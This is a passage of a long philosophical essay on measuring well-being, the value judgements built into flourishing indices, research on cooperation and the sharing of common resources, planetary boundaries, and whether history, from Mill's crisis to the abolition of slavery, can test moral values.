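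The friend or doctor may also be wrong. A nun who has given up property and marriage may look deprived to someone who doesn't share her faith. One test is to see what people choose after their options improve. If women who get the chance to study rarely want to give it up, their earlier contentment was probably not good evidence that they would gain nothing from school. Outsiders have less reason to think nuns are deprived if most of them stay when they are free to leave. New surroundings also shape what people want, so the test is imperfect, but it is better than accepting every report of satisfaction or dismissing the inconvenient ones.

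The same doubt applies to a surprising result in the Global Flourishing Study. In the United States and Argentina, adults who grew up in financial difficulty reported more meaning in their lives than others did. They may have learned from hardship what matters, or learned to expect less, and we can't tell which from their answers.

### Claims that contain a value judgement

To test the claim that living in East Saint Louis, a poor American city, harms well-being, researchers have to decide what well-being is. Anna Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. According to *Questioning origins*, she defines a mixed claim as one that states a causal or statistical relationship, where the definition of at least one of the things related presupposes a value judgement, such as a moral or political one. Preferring simple theories is not a value judgement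 in this sense.

Philosophers already knew that values affect which subjects scientists study and how much evidence they demand before accepting a risky conclusion. In *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova argues that mixed claims are different because the claims themselves contain value judgements. "This drug improves well-being" contains a judgement about what is good for someone, while "this drug dissolves in water" does not, even if the chemist studies the drug because she cares about the sick.

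Using evidence that already contains a value judgement as a guide to values is sometimes circular. Suppose divorced people rated their relationships three points lower than married people did, and answered everything else the same way. Two of the index's twelve questions are about relationships, so the married people would score half a point higher overall. VanderWeele and colleagues found almost exactly that gap, with married people scoring 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. The real gap may well have other sources, but anyone who cites it as proof that good relationships make people flourish is partly repeating the index's definition of flourishing. Similarly, researchers would need to remove the questions about character before using the index to show that virtue benefits people.

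In most cases, though, the findings are still empirical, and only their bearing on which lives are better depends on the value judgement. Richer countries score higher on the ladder but report less meaning, and nothing in the definition of the ladder guaranteed either result. These results favour richer countries if a higher ladder score makes a life better, but not if more meaning does.

A conditional finding is still useful to someone who is uncertain. The official can divide "clubs improve well-being" into separate claims about whether clubs make people feel better, give them more of what they want or bring them more friends. Each result affects the score under the account of well-being to which it is relevant, and she weights the scores by her credences as before. The results alone can't establish which account is correct, just as research on isolation can't show that harming people is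 wrong.

Alexandrova doesn't want scientists to always split mixed claims up like this. Governments want to know whether people are doing well, and someone has to decide which results to report and how much weight to give them. Even small decisions can change the rankings. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether money is part of flourishing or only a cause of it, so they publish the index both with and without the financial questions. Adding those questions moves India from twelfth to nineteenth and Sweden from eighteenth to thirteenth.

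Researchers disagree about who should make these decisions. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Wellbeing* describes three approaches. Some people want to derive measures from philosophical theories. Others prefer direct measures, such as asking people how satisfied they are, and want to focus on what affects the answers. A third group, which includes Alexandrova, wants to develop theories and measures together. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she thinks theories such as hedonism can inspire a measure but can't justify it.

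*Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that a measure's legitimacy depends on whether people chose its values openly, included those it affects and paid attention to their conflicts, not on whether they got well-being "right". People who follow this process may still not agree on a list of what well-being includes. In *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, people in five countries chose the statements that best described flourishing. No statement won a majority, although the order of popularity was similar in every country.

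This is a sensible standard for a national statistics office, which has to serve people who will never agree, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what is good for people. A fair and open meeting could adopt a measure that leaves out something important, and its decision would not weaken her reasons for thinking it important. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, note that scientists already use many methods side by side, while philosophers have mostly resisted the idea that there is more than one concept of well-being. Having several measures helps someone who is unsure which philosopher is right, as long as she can see the separate results before they are averaged.

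### When a scale becomes a standard

A scale's value judgements become hard to see once people use it to grade something. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested how well 28 language models of the time supported human flourishing. They used VanderWeele's six domains and added a seventh, faith and spirituality, partly because a research group that studies faith had found that active churchgoers flourish more. VanderWeele himself had treated religious community as a path to flourishing, not as a part of it, and something can help people flourish without being part of what flourishing is.

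The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall but only 43 on faith. Without that dimension, its score would have been about 78. The pass mark was 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is "somewhat arbitrary". A company that trained its models to pass would adopt all these choices, whether or not its users agreed with them.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI systems to help people flourish, but stress that what makes a good life varies with culture, personal development and circumstances. They think users and communities should choose the goals, and warn that a system with hidden values could become paternalistic while its makers believed they were being kind. Letting users choose avoids imposing one list on everyone. But it relies on what people already want, so a woman who has learned to expect little might choose a system that helps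 her be content with it.

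## What research on cooperation and sustainability shows

People do better when they have someone to count on, but well-being surveys don't explain why people so often let one another down, or what prevents it. Economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied these questions, and environmental researchers have asked which ways of life everyone on Earth could sustain.

### Why people fail to cooperate

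Suppose you and your neighbour share a drainage ditch. Whoever spends a week clearing it gives up three units of benefit, and the better drainage is worth two units to each farm. If you both do the work, each farm gains four units from the better drainage. The table shows the net result for each of you, with yours first.

| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **You work** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
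| **You stay home** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If your neighbour works, you get 2 by staying home and 1 by working. If he stays home, you get 0 by staying home and −1 by working. You do better at home whatever he does, and the same is true of him. But if you both stay home, you each get 0, while if you both worked, you would each get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call someone who takes the benefit without contributing a free rider.

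Farmers usually meet again, which can make cooperating the better choice. Suppose your neighbour will work every year until you stay home, and then never again. If p is the chance each year that you will both still be there the next, working every year is worth 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p). Staying home is worth 2 once and nothing afterwards, so working is better if p is above one half. If p is 0.9, working is worth 10. Even a selfish farmer therefore has a reason to cooperate with a neighbour who will remember, but not with a stranger passing through.

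Other problems of cooperation have a different structure. Drivers need to know which side of the road other people will use, but they don't gain by free riding on a rule about it. Two people who both want the same fish may lose more by fighting over it than the fish is worth, so both gain from any rule that settles who gets it.

### What sixty societies approve of

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory and evolutionary biology to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because people can settle a conflict by displaying strength and giving way to the stronger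 side, which harms both sides less than a fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think all seven are morally good.

To test this, they used an archive of anthropologists' reports called the Human Relations Area Files. They chose 60 societies from around the world, each documented in at least 1,200 pages and by an ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. They found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, from sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three of them resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

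This produced 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated. Seven other paragraphs reported that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They had a computer count words associated with each kind of behaviour, then used the counts to predict how a human reader would have coded each paragraph.

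| Behaviour | Found in 60 societies by readers | Predicted in 256 societies by word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |
| Helping family | 78% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Being brave (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15% | 47% |

The computer's figures are probably too high. In one check, human readers found 138 paragraphs that expressed family values. The computer identified 579, and 469 of them were mistakes. It counts a word like "clan" towards family values regardless of what the paragraph says about clans. Alfano and colleagues argue that it overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the seven values are probably about as common in the other 196 societies as in the first 60. But word counts are a poor way to tell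 whether people approve of something, so the evidence that no society condemns these behaviours still comes mainly from the smaller study.

That study also has weaknesses. Its coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so the 15% figure for dividing disputed goods may mean only that few anthropologists wrote about it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, warns that research based on coded ethnographies often suffers from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

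When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa admired healers and did not value fighting. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun children were encouraged to steal from other houses. The researchers think such cases show one cooperative value competing with another, as when people admire a thief's courage. That may be true, but with seven values to choose from, a researcher could explain away almost any such exception.

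Critics of the first study doubted that morality is only about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere seem to care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig don't see it as a failure to cooperate. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about sex and corpses may also solve problems of cooperation, such as keeping couples together or protecting others from disease, but they accept that nobody has yet shown that all of morality is about cooperation.

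Even so, the evidence makes it much harder to believe that moral codes have nothing in common. It is less useful for choosing between moral theories, because the societies ranked the shared values differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group, while others put the group first. The philosopher David Wong finds the same conflict within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

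People can also agree that fairness is good but disagree about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

Someone who wanted to infer what is right from the near-universal approval would need a bridge premise, perhaps that whatever almost every society approves of is probably right. The results themselves give a reason to doubt this one. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies differed in what people could own, and that in some of them people could own each other. Respect for property, the most widespread of the seven values, would then have included respect for the claims of slave owners. (Whether a moral belief is more trustworthy because it evolved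 to help people cooperate is a separate question.)

### Experiments with punishment

Economists study free riding with a laboratory experiment called a public-goods game. In a common design, four people each get 20 tokens, which are worth money, and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one person gives nothing while the rest give everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

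People typically start by giving a fair amount, then give less and less as they see others holding back. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. For each token a player spent on punishment, the person punished lost three. Many players paid to punish free riders, even though they would never be grouped with the same person again. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

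Punishment costs both sides money. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of ten and fifty rounds. Over fifty rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because once people were cooperating they rarely needed to punish anyone. Over ten rounds, the gains from cooperation didn't outweigh the cost of punishment.

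The results also depend on who is playing. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), mostly with university students. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given at least as much as they had. This seems to have been partly revenge, since people who had just been punished were more likely to do it. With punishment allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

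People punished generous members more in places where the rule of law was weak and where survey respondents were more tolerant of things like tax evasion and fare dodging. An experiment with sixteen groups of students can't establish why. But the same rules had very different effects in different cities, which is strong evidence against the simple view that groups will cooperate if their members can punish each other.

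People can also discourage free riders without fines. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* compares societies and concludes that cooperative norms tend to go with a preference for gossiping about offenders over confronting them physically. Cooperation was also more closely related to a society's emphasis on tolerance than to its emphasis on unselfishness. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that praising self-sacrifice is the way to increase cooperation.

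Someone choosing a policy can treat these results as ordinary facts. If the official deciding between cash and clubs expects members to share the cooking and cleaning, she should find out how people in her city treat free riders and anyone who complains about them. The answer might change the clubs' scores on all three of her moral views. It wouldn't show that the Athenian students were wrong to punish generous people, though she may well think they were.

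### Ostrom's conditions for sharing resources

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it. Each herder gets the full profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage it does, so everyone keeps adding cows. Hardin thought the remedy was private ownership or government control.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities had found other solutions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined villages that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for at least a century, and in one case for more than a thousand years. She compared them with cases that had failed, and identified eight conditions that the successful ones tended to meet:

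1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in keeping with what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors, who are users themselves or answer to them, check on both the resource and the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
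7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. For large resources, local groups belong to larger organisations that handle wider problems.

Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, shows how this can work. Under a rule dating from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check, because they could see how much hay a family had. The official who fined violators kept half the fines, so he had good reason to look for them.

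Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the conditions against 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They concluded that the evidence supported the conditions well, but recommended dividing three of them in two. For instance, knowing who may fish in a lake is different from knowing where the lake's fish population begins and ends. They also discussed critics who thought that strict boundaries don't suit every community and that the list omits outside influences such as markets.

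This is better evidence about real life than a laboratory game, but nobody assigned monitors to villages at random, so communities whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier both to set up fair rules and to look after their forests. A village could also meet most of the conditions on the list and still fail because of a drought or a new road. We can reasonably conclude that these arrangements often help shared resources last, and that Hardin was wrong to think people had only two options.

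### Meeting needs within environmental limits

Even a village that manages its pasture perfectly depends on a climate it doesn't control. The economist Kate Raworth combined human needs and environmental limits in a doughnut-shaped diagram. The inner edge marks the least people need, and the outer edge marks the most pressure the planet can safely bear. The outer edge comes from the planetary boundaries, nine limits scientists proposed on things such as greenhouse gases, fertiliser and the loss of forests. These limits are meant to keep the Earth close to the fairly stable conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age.

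In *A good life for all within planetary boundaries*, O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues (2018) examined whether any country was inside the doughnut, meaning that it met minimum social standards without exceeding environmental limits. They compared about 150 countries on seven measures of resource use and eleven social measures, using data mostly from 2011. They counted the resources used to make what each country's people consumed, including imports, and divided each limit equally among everyone on Earth. Each person's share of carbon dioxide was 1.61 tonnes a year.

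No country met all eleven social thresholds while staying within all seven limits. Austria, Germany and the Netherlands met every threshold but used too many resources. The United States met nine thresholds and exceeded every limit. Sri Lanka stayed within every limit but met only three thresholds. Vietnam did unusually well, meeting six thresholds and exceeding only the carbon dioxide limit.

Some needs took far fewer resources than others. O'Neill and colleagues estimated that everyone could have enough food, basic sanitation, electricity and an income above $1.90 a day without going much beyond the limits. Goals such as secondary education and high life satisfaction were associated with resource use two to six times the sustainable level. These estimates reflect what countries were doing, and it may be possible to meet the same goals with fewer resources. Having friends or relatives to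 depend on was only weakly related to resource use, and there is no obvious reason why friendship should require high carbon emissions.

*Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) gives more recent figures for the world as a whole. It uses 35 indicators and tracks as many as possible from 2000 to 2022. On the median social indicator, the share of people falling short fell from 47% to 35%, which is still nearly three billion people. On the median environmental indicator, the world's overshoot of the limit rose from 75% to 96%. The world now exceeds at least six of the nine planetary boundaries.

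The median hides large differences. The share of people without internet access fell from 93% to 37%, while the share living under autocratic governments rose from 46% to 71%. Fanning and Raworth also compared groups of countries in 2017:

| Countries | Share of world population | Median share of environmental overshoot | Median share of social shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 20% | 15% | 44% | 2% |
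| Middle 40% | 43% | 52% | 33% |
| Poorest 40% | 42% | 4% | 63% |

The researchers did not repeat the country-by-country test, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that no country is inside the doughnut. They see their results as a reason for countries to stop depending on economic growth. The figures show that world output more than doubled while the environmental indicators got worse, but they don't show what would have happened to poor people with less growth. They are also consistent with the view that cleaner technology could deliver both growth and lower emissions.

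### Where the thresholds come from

Raworth chose the original social goals from governments' submissions to a United Nations conference on sustainable development in 2012. She kept the eleven priorities that at least half of the 80 submissions mentioned. O'Neill and colleagues then decided how much of each was enough. For democratic quality, they used a score of 0.80, roughly that of the United States and the United Kingdom. For life satisfaction, they used 6.5 on the 0-to-10 ladder. They describe these choices as "undoubtedly subjective" but think them reasonable.

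For the newer version, Fanning and Raworth preferred indicators that the United Nations already monitors and that have an officially recognised minimum. They also asked colleagues for comments. They admit that some thresholds have no official standing, such as the one for homicide, which counts people as falling short if they live in a country with five or more homicides per 100,000 people.

The 2018 and 2025 studies get different results on income mostly because the researchers changed what they count as enough. In the 2018 study, a country passed the income test if 95% of its people had more than $1.90 a day, and 68% of countries passed. In the 2025 study, the poverty line is at least $15 a day, and 73% of the world's people are below it.

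O'Neill and colleagues might have found that a good life needs far fewer resources if they had asked about daily feelings instead of using the ladder, because national income is linked to answers on the ladder but not clearly to daily feelings. This gives a hedonist a reason to doubt their estimate for life satisfaction, but not their estimate for food.

The environmental limits also involve judgements about what risks are acceptable. Fanning and Raworth measure overshoot by comparing how far an indicator has moved from its pre-industrial level with how far the limit would let it move:

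Overshoot = (current level − pre-industrial level) / (limit − pre-industrial level) − 1

The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and 416 in 2021–2022, a rise of 136. A limit of 350 allows a rise of 70, so the actual rise exceeds it by 94%. A limit of 450 allows a rise of 170, and the actual rise is 20% below that. Chemists can measure the concentration, and climate scientists can estimate how much more damage to expect at 450 than at 350, but someone still has to decide how much risk of that damage to accept.

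Dividing each limit equally among everyone alive is also a moral choice. O'Neill and colleagues mention alternatives, such as basing countries' shares on their past use or making those that polluted most in the past cut back further. They chose equal shares to find out how well everyone could live if resources were divided equally. If a country exceeds its share, then, not everyone could live as its people do, though its people might be able to keep living that way for a long time if most of the world stayed poor.

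### Cooperation among the wrong people

Ostrom's first condition is that a group should know who belongs to it. In Törbel, a statute of 1483 barred outsiders who bought land there from using the shared pastures. This probably helped to protect the grass, but we can't judge from the condition of the grass whether the rule was fair to the newcomers.

Price-fixing companies can meet several of Ostrom's conditions. In the 1990s, a handful of firms secretly agreed on the price of lysine, an additive in animal feed. Each firm had a sales quota and reported its sales to the others every month. A firm that exceeded its quota was supposed to compensate the others by buying lysine from them at the end of the year. An executive was recorded saying that competitors were friends and customers were the enemy. The firms solved their own prisoner's dilemma at the expense of farmers.

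Whole societies can do the same. The citizens of ancient Sparta ate together in shared messes, prized courage and deferred to their elders, so they would have done well on several of Curry and colleagues' seven values. They lived off the work of the helots, a much larger population they held in subjection. According to ancient writers, Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not count as murder. The arrangement lasted roughly three centuries in Messenia. The helots there rebelled, as Railton's account of neglected groups would lead us to expect, but they became free only after a foreign army invaded.

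Curry and colleagues say that cooperation counts as bad only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, such as when a gang of thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. On this view, the lysine firms did wrong because they undermined a market that could have benefited everyone in it.

This works for the cartel, but only because we already think the farmers' losses count. A Spartan could agree that larger forms of cooperation matter more and still deny that helots were eligible to take part. To answer him, we have to explain why they should have been, but in game theory the set of players is given. Favouring larger forms of cooperation also doesn't help those who have little to offer as partners. A severely disabled child may never be able to return a favour, and a hen won't. Moral theories differ on what we owe them, and studies of human cooperation that leave them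 out can't show which theory is right.

So "this norm helps a group cooperate" supports "this norm is right" only with a premise about who belongs in the group and what the group is cooperating to do. The same is true of durability. People sometimes suggest that a way of life must have something to be said for it if it has lasted for centuries, and there is some truth in this, because it must at least have fed enough people to keep going. Sparta passed that test. (Whether better moral principles tend to replace worse ones over time is a further question, about change and not survival.)

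### Whether sustainability matters on every theory

A defender of sustainability could accept all this, and grant that lasting isn't proof of goodness, but reply that almost anything good has to last to be worth much. Happiness, friendship, knowledge and respect for rights all need living people, and people need food and a tolerable climate. Whatever turns out to be valuable, there will be more of it if we don't ruin the soil. Someone unsure which moral theory is true would then still have a reason to favour sustainability.

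Much of this is right, for the same reason that almost every moral theory favours a well that prevents cholera. The case for preserving fertile soil may be even stronger, because it also gives later generations the chance to correct our moral mistakes.

But sustaining something preserves what is bad about it as well as what is good. Making Sparta more sustainable would not have helped the helots. A farm that keeps hens in cramped cages could run on solar power and recycle all its waste, but anyone who thinks the hens' lives are worse than not existing should still want it to close. The reply therefore supports preserving the conditions that any decent future would need, but not whatever institutions happen to exist.

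It is also weaker on some theories than on others. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large change in how a society uses resources affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, almost everyone alive might never have been born if the society had conserved more. If their lives are still worth living, the decision to use up the resources hasn't made them worse off. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to say whom the decision has wronged. Supporters of such views still have reason to protect people already alive, including children who may live to see the next century, but they may have much less reason to care about the century after that.

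Moral theories that agree about the goal may still disagree about how to reach it. O'Neill and colleagues note that a growing population makes it harder to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. A utilitarian might consider compulsory restrictions on family size if they did enough good, while many defenders of rights would reject them however much they helped the climate.

The hardest conflicts are between future needs and present ones. In Fanning and Raworth's figures, the poorest 40% of countries exceed their equal share of only two limits, those for nitrogen and phosphorus, which farmers use as fertiliser. In those countries, 60% of people fall short on the median social indicator. If their farmers used less fertiliser, rivers and coastal waters would be cleaner, but some families might have less to eat. On almost any moral theory, it would be good if agronomists found ways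 to grow as much food with less fertiliser. Where they can't, almost every theory gives some weight to both food and clean rivers, but theories differ on how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

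## History as a test of values

As Sparta shows, the survival of a way of life is a poor test of its values. A better test may be what happened to people who tried to live by those values, and whether they still accepted them afterwards.

### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of life as long as they don't injure others. In the passage Lee quotes in *Experiments in Living*, Mill says there should be "different experiments of living" so that people can find out in practice what each is worth.

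*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) argues that Mill's own life was such an experiment. His father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that Bentham recognised no differences of quality between pleasures, and thought it arbitrary which objects people took pleasure in. In *Crisis In My Mental History*, a chapter of his autobiography, Mill recalls first reading Bentham in the winter of 1821 and resolving to be "a reformer of the world". He identified his own happiness entirely with that aim. In 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to believe that a good life requires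 people to cultivate their feelings.

Anderson treats Mill's crisis as evidence against Bentham's account of the good. Mill had sincerely tried to live by that account, but he couldn't use it to understand what had gone wrong. He could understand it with his later view, which allowed that some pleasures, such as pleasure in something beautiful or noble, are better in kind than others. On this approach, a crisis is evidence against an ideal if living by the ideal leads people into the crisis and they can make sense of it only by giving the ideal up.

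This test doesn't need an outsider's standard, because Bentham would have agreed that Mill's misery was bad. But a follower of Bentham could say that Mill had pursued pleasure in the wrong way, and that people should read more Wordsworth if his poems cheer them up. So Mill's crisis is better evidence that Bentham's theory is hard to live by than that it is false.

The cause of the crisis is also uncertain. Landow, summarising another critic, notes that Mill's recovery began when he wept over an account of a father's death, and that Mill never connected this with his own domineering father. Perhaps James Mill caused the crisis, rather than Bentham's theory. Bentham himself seems to have lived happily by the theory until he was 84. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is struck by how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill's life could not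 be repeated with a kinder father to see whether thectheory alone would have led to the same crisis.

### Value judgements as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people could test all their value judgements in experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that a value judgement is a prediction that if you act in a certain way, you will value the consequences (roughly, "try it, you'll like it"). For example, a woman who loves ice cream might find that it gives her a stomach ache. She could take pills, give up ice cream or switch to a lactose-free kind. If she judges that switching would be best, she can try it and see whether she is satisfied.

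The standard objection is that this tests only means. The woman finds out how to enjoy dessert without pain, but she never tests whether enjoyment is good. Dewey replied that nobody can judge an end properly without knowing what it takes to reach it and what it leads to. Suppose you are walking to a lake and come to a deep ditch. The only log you could cross on is narrow, you have poor balance, and there is a bear on the other side. In looking for a way to reach the lake, you have learned that reaching it isn't worth the danger.

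You changed your mind because you already wanted not to fall or be eaten. Dewey accepted that people always rely on some values they aren't questioning at the time, but he thought they could question those values later.

The official's trial of community clubs measured what the clubs did for people. Dewey would also want to know whether people who had lived with the clubs for a few years still valued close ties as much as they had expected to. They might find that neighbours who help a lot also pry a lot. If so, the official might change her mind about both how well clubs provide close ties and how much those ties matter.

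Dewey thought people's reactions also need testing, since some regrets come from old habits and some complaints are unreasonable. He didn't think one person's satisfaction was enough, because other people's claims, and their approval or disapproval, are separate sources of evidence.

A society may have to change its practices before it can test the values that govern how people treat each other. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein points out that American courts ordered schools to desegregate in 1954 against massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Same-sex marriage began to gain broad support in the United States only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. In both cases, reformers had failed to convince much of the public by argument. Fuerstein thinks living with the change helped because institutions affect whom people know, and people learn to respond to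 others' concerns through their relationships with them. That seems plausible, but people also get used to bad arrangements, so we can't tell from their later approval alone whether they have learned something or just adjusted.

### The abolition of slavery

John Newton, an eighteenth-century slave trader, was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how he later looked back on it with horror, once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Millions of people went through a similar change over the next century. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that they were learning something without assuming that our present beliefs are right.

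Part of her answer is that defenders of slavery made predictions. In Fuerstein's summary of her study of Britain, they expected freed slaves to work only as much as they needed to survive, which would ruin the economy. They expected this because they believed black people were naturally lazy and didn't care about comforts beyond subsistence. Slaveholders also claimed, according to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), that the people they held were a contented peasantry. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since contented workers shouldn't have to be whipped to make them work.

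After emancipation, freed people did work for wages. Industrial growth also made prosperity depend much less on the kind of farm labour slaves had done. These results mattered more for some defences of slavery than for others.

| Defence of slavery | Bearing of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Without forced labour, the economy will collapse | Strong evidence against it |
| Black people are too lazy to be free | Strong evidence against it, because people worked when they had something to gain |
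| Some people are born to serve others, whatever they are like | None |

Fuerstein accepts that slavery could be economically worse than free labour without being morally worse. Slavery would have been just as wrong if slave plantations had gone on outproducing free farms. The economic outcome took away the reasons many people had given for thinking it wasn't wrong to own people, but it didn't directly test whether it was wrong.

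The outcome was also less clear at the time than this suggests. Jamaica's plantations produced much less sugar after emancipation, and many people in Britain concluded that the experiment had failed. But many of the freed people had left the plantations to farm for themselves, and they could say this was why they had wanted freedom, even if a planter might call it idleness.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, therefore gives the freed people a central role in interpreting the experiment. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery, and in each, freed people fought over the terms. She argues that these struggles changed what others understood by freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people. They also produced more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted on their moral arguments alone, since someone can be sure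 that slavery is wrong without having considered whether a free worker may refuse to cut sugar cane.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

Slavery is now illegal in every country. Michael Huemer (2016) thinks this is part of a much wider trend toward liberalism, and that the trend is evidence for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals, and opposes needless coercion and violence. Many self-described conservatives are liberals in this sense.

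His evidence goes back centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In the Middle Ages, people could be executed for stealing cabbages. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Women could vote almost nowhere until around 1920.

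Huemer argues that biological evolution can't explain the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people to have more surviving children, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never did, evolution doesn't explain why people hold them now. If they have only recently begun to help, the change was still far too fast for evolution. Americans abolished segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had been having fewer children.

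Culture can change faster, but Huemer thinks cultural explanations rely on coincidence. Even if slavery suited farming better than industry, that wouldn't explain why people also turned against torture, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from politics. These changes fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.

Huemer's own explanation is that people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reasoning, as they do with mathematical truths, but that emotion and upbringing distort their judgement. In every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and see some of their society's errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but wouldn't extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted toleration for other believers, later reformers could more easily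 argue for extending it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they have better arguments and because thoughtful people are more likely to become writers, professors and leaders.

He argues that if people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition probable. He doesn't claim that the injustice physically caused abolition. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, but educated and influential people have led campaigns for terrible ideas as well as good ones. In the early twentieth century, many professors and writers supported eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit.

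The trend is also less steady than Huemer suggests. He wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but in Fanning and Raworth's figures, the share of people living under autocratic governments has grown since 2000. A few decades of decline don't undo several centuries of change, but they make it harder to see that change as a steady discovery of the truth.

### Explanations that don't need moral truth

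The philosopher Nathan Cofnas offers another explanation of the trend in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020). He challenges Huemer's assumption that values would drift apart if there were no moral truths to discover, and describes two processes that would push societies towards liberalism even without such truths.

The first is self-interest. Few people are kings or slave owners, so most people have something to gain from equal rights and limits on rulers. The second is that as societies become richer and more advanced, they get better at suppressing violence, and people find it easier to empathise with one another. Greater empathy would help explain why so many changes happened together, since someone who can imagine being a slave can also imagine being tortured or bombed.

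Self-interest explains why slaves wanted freedom and women wanted the vote. It doesn't easily explain why people in Britain who had never met a slave campaigned for abolition, so Cofnas's explanation also relies on empathy. A realist might reply that empathy is how people notice that others matter. Cofnas argues that evolution gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so beliefs based on it are also open to a debunking argument.

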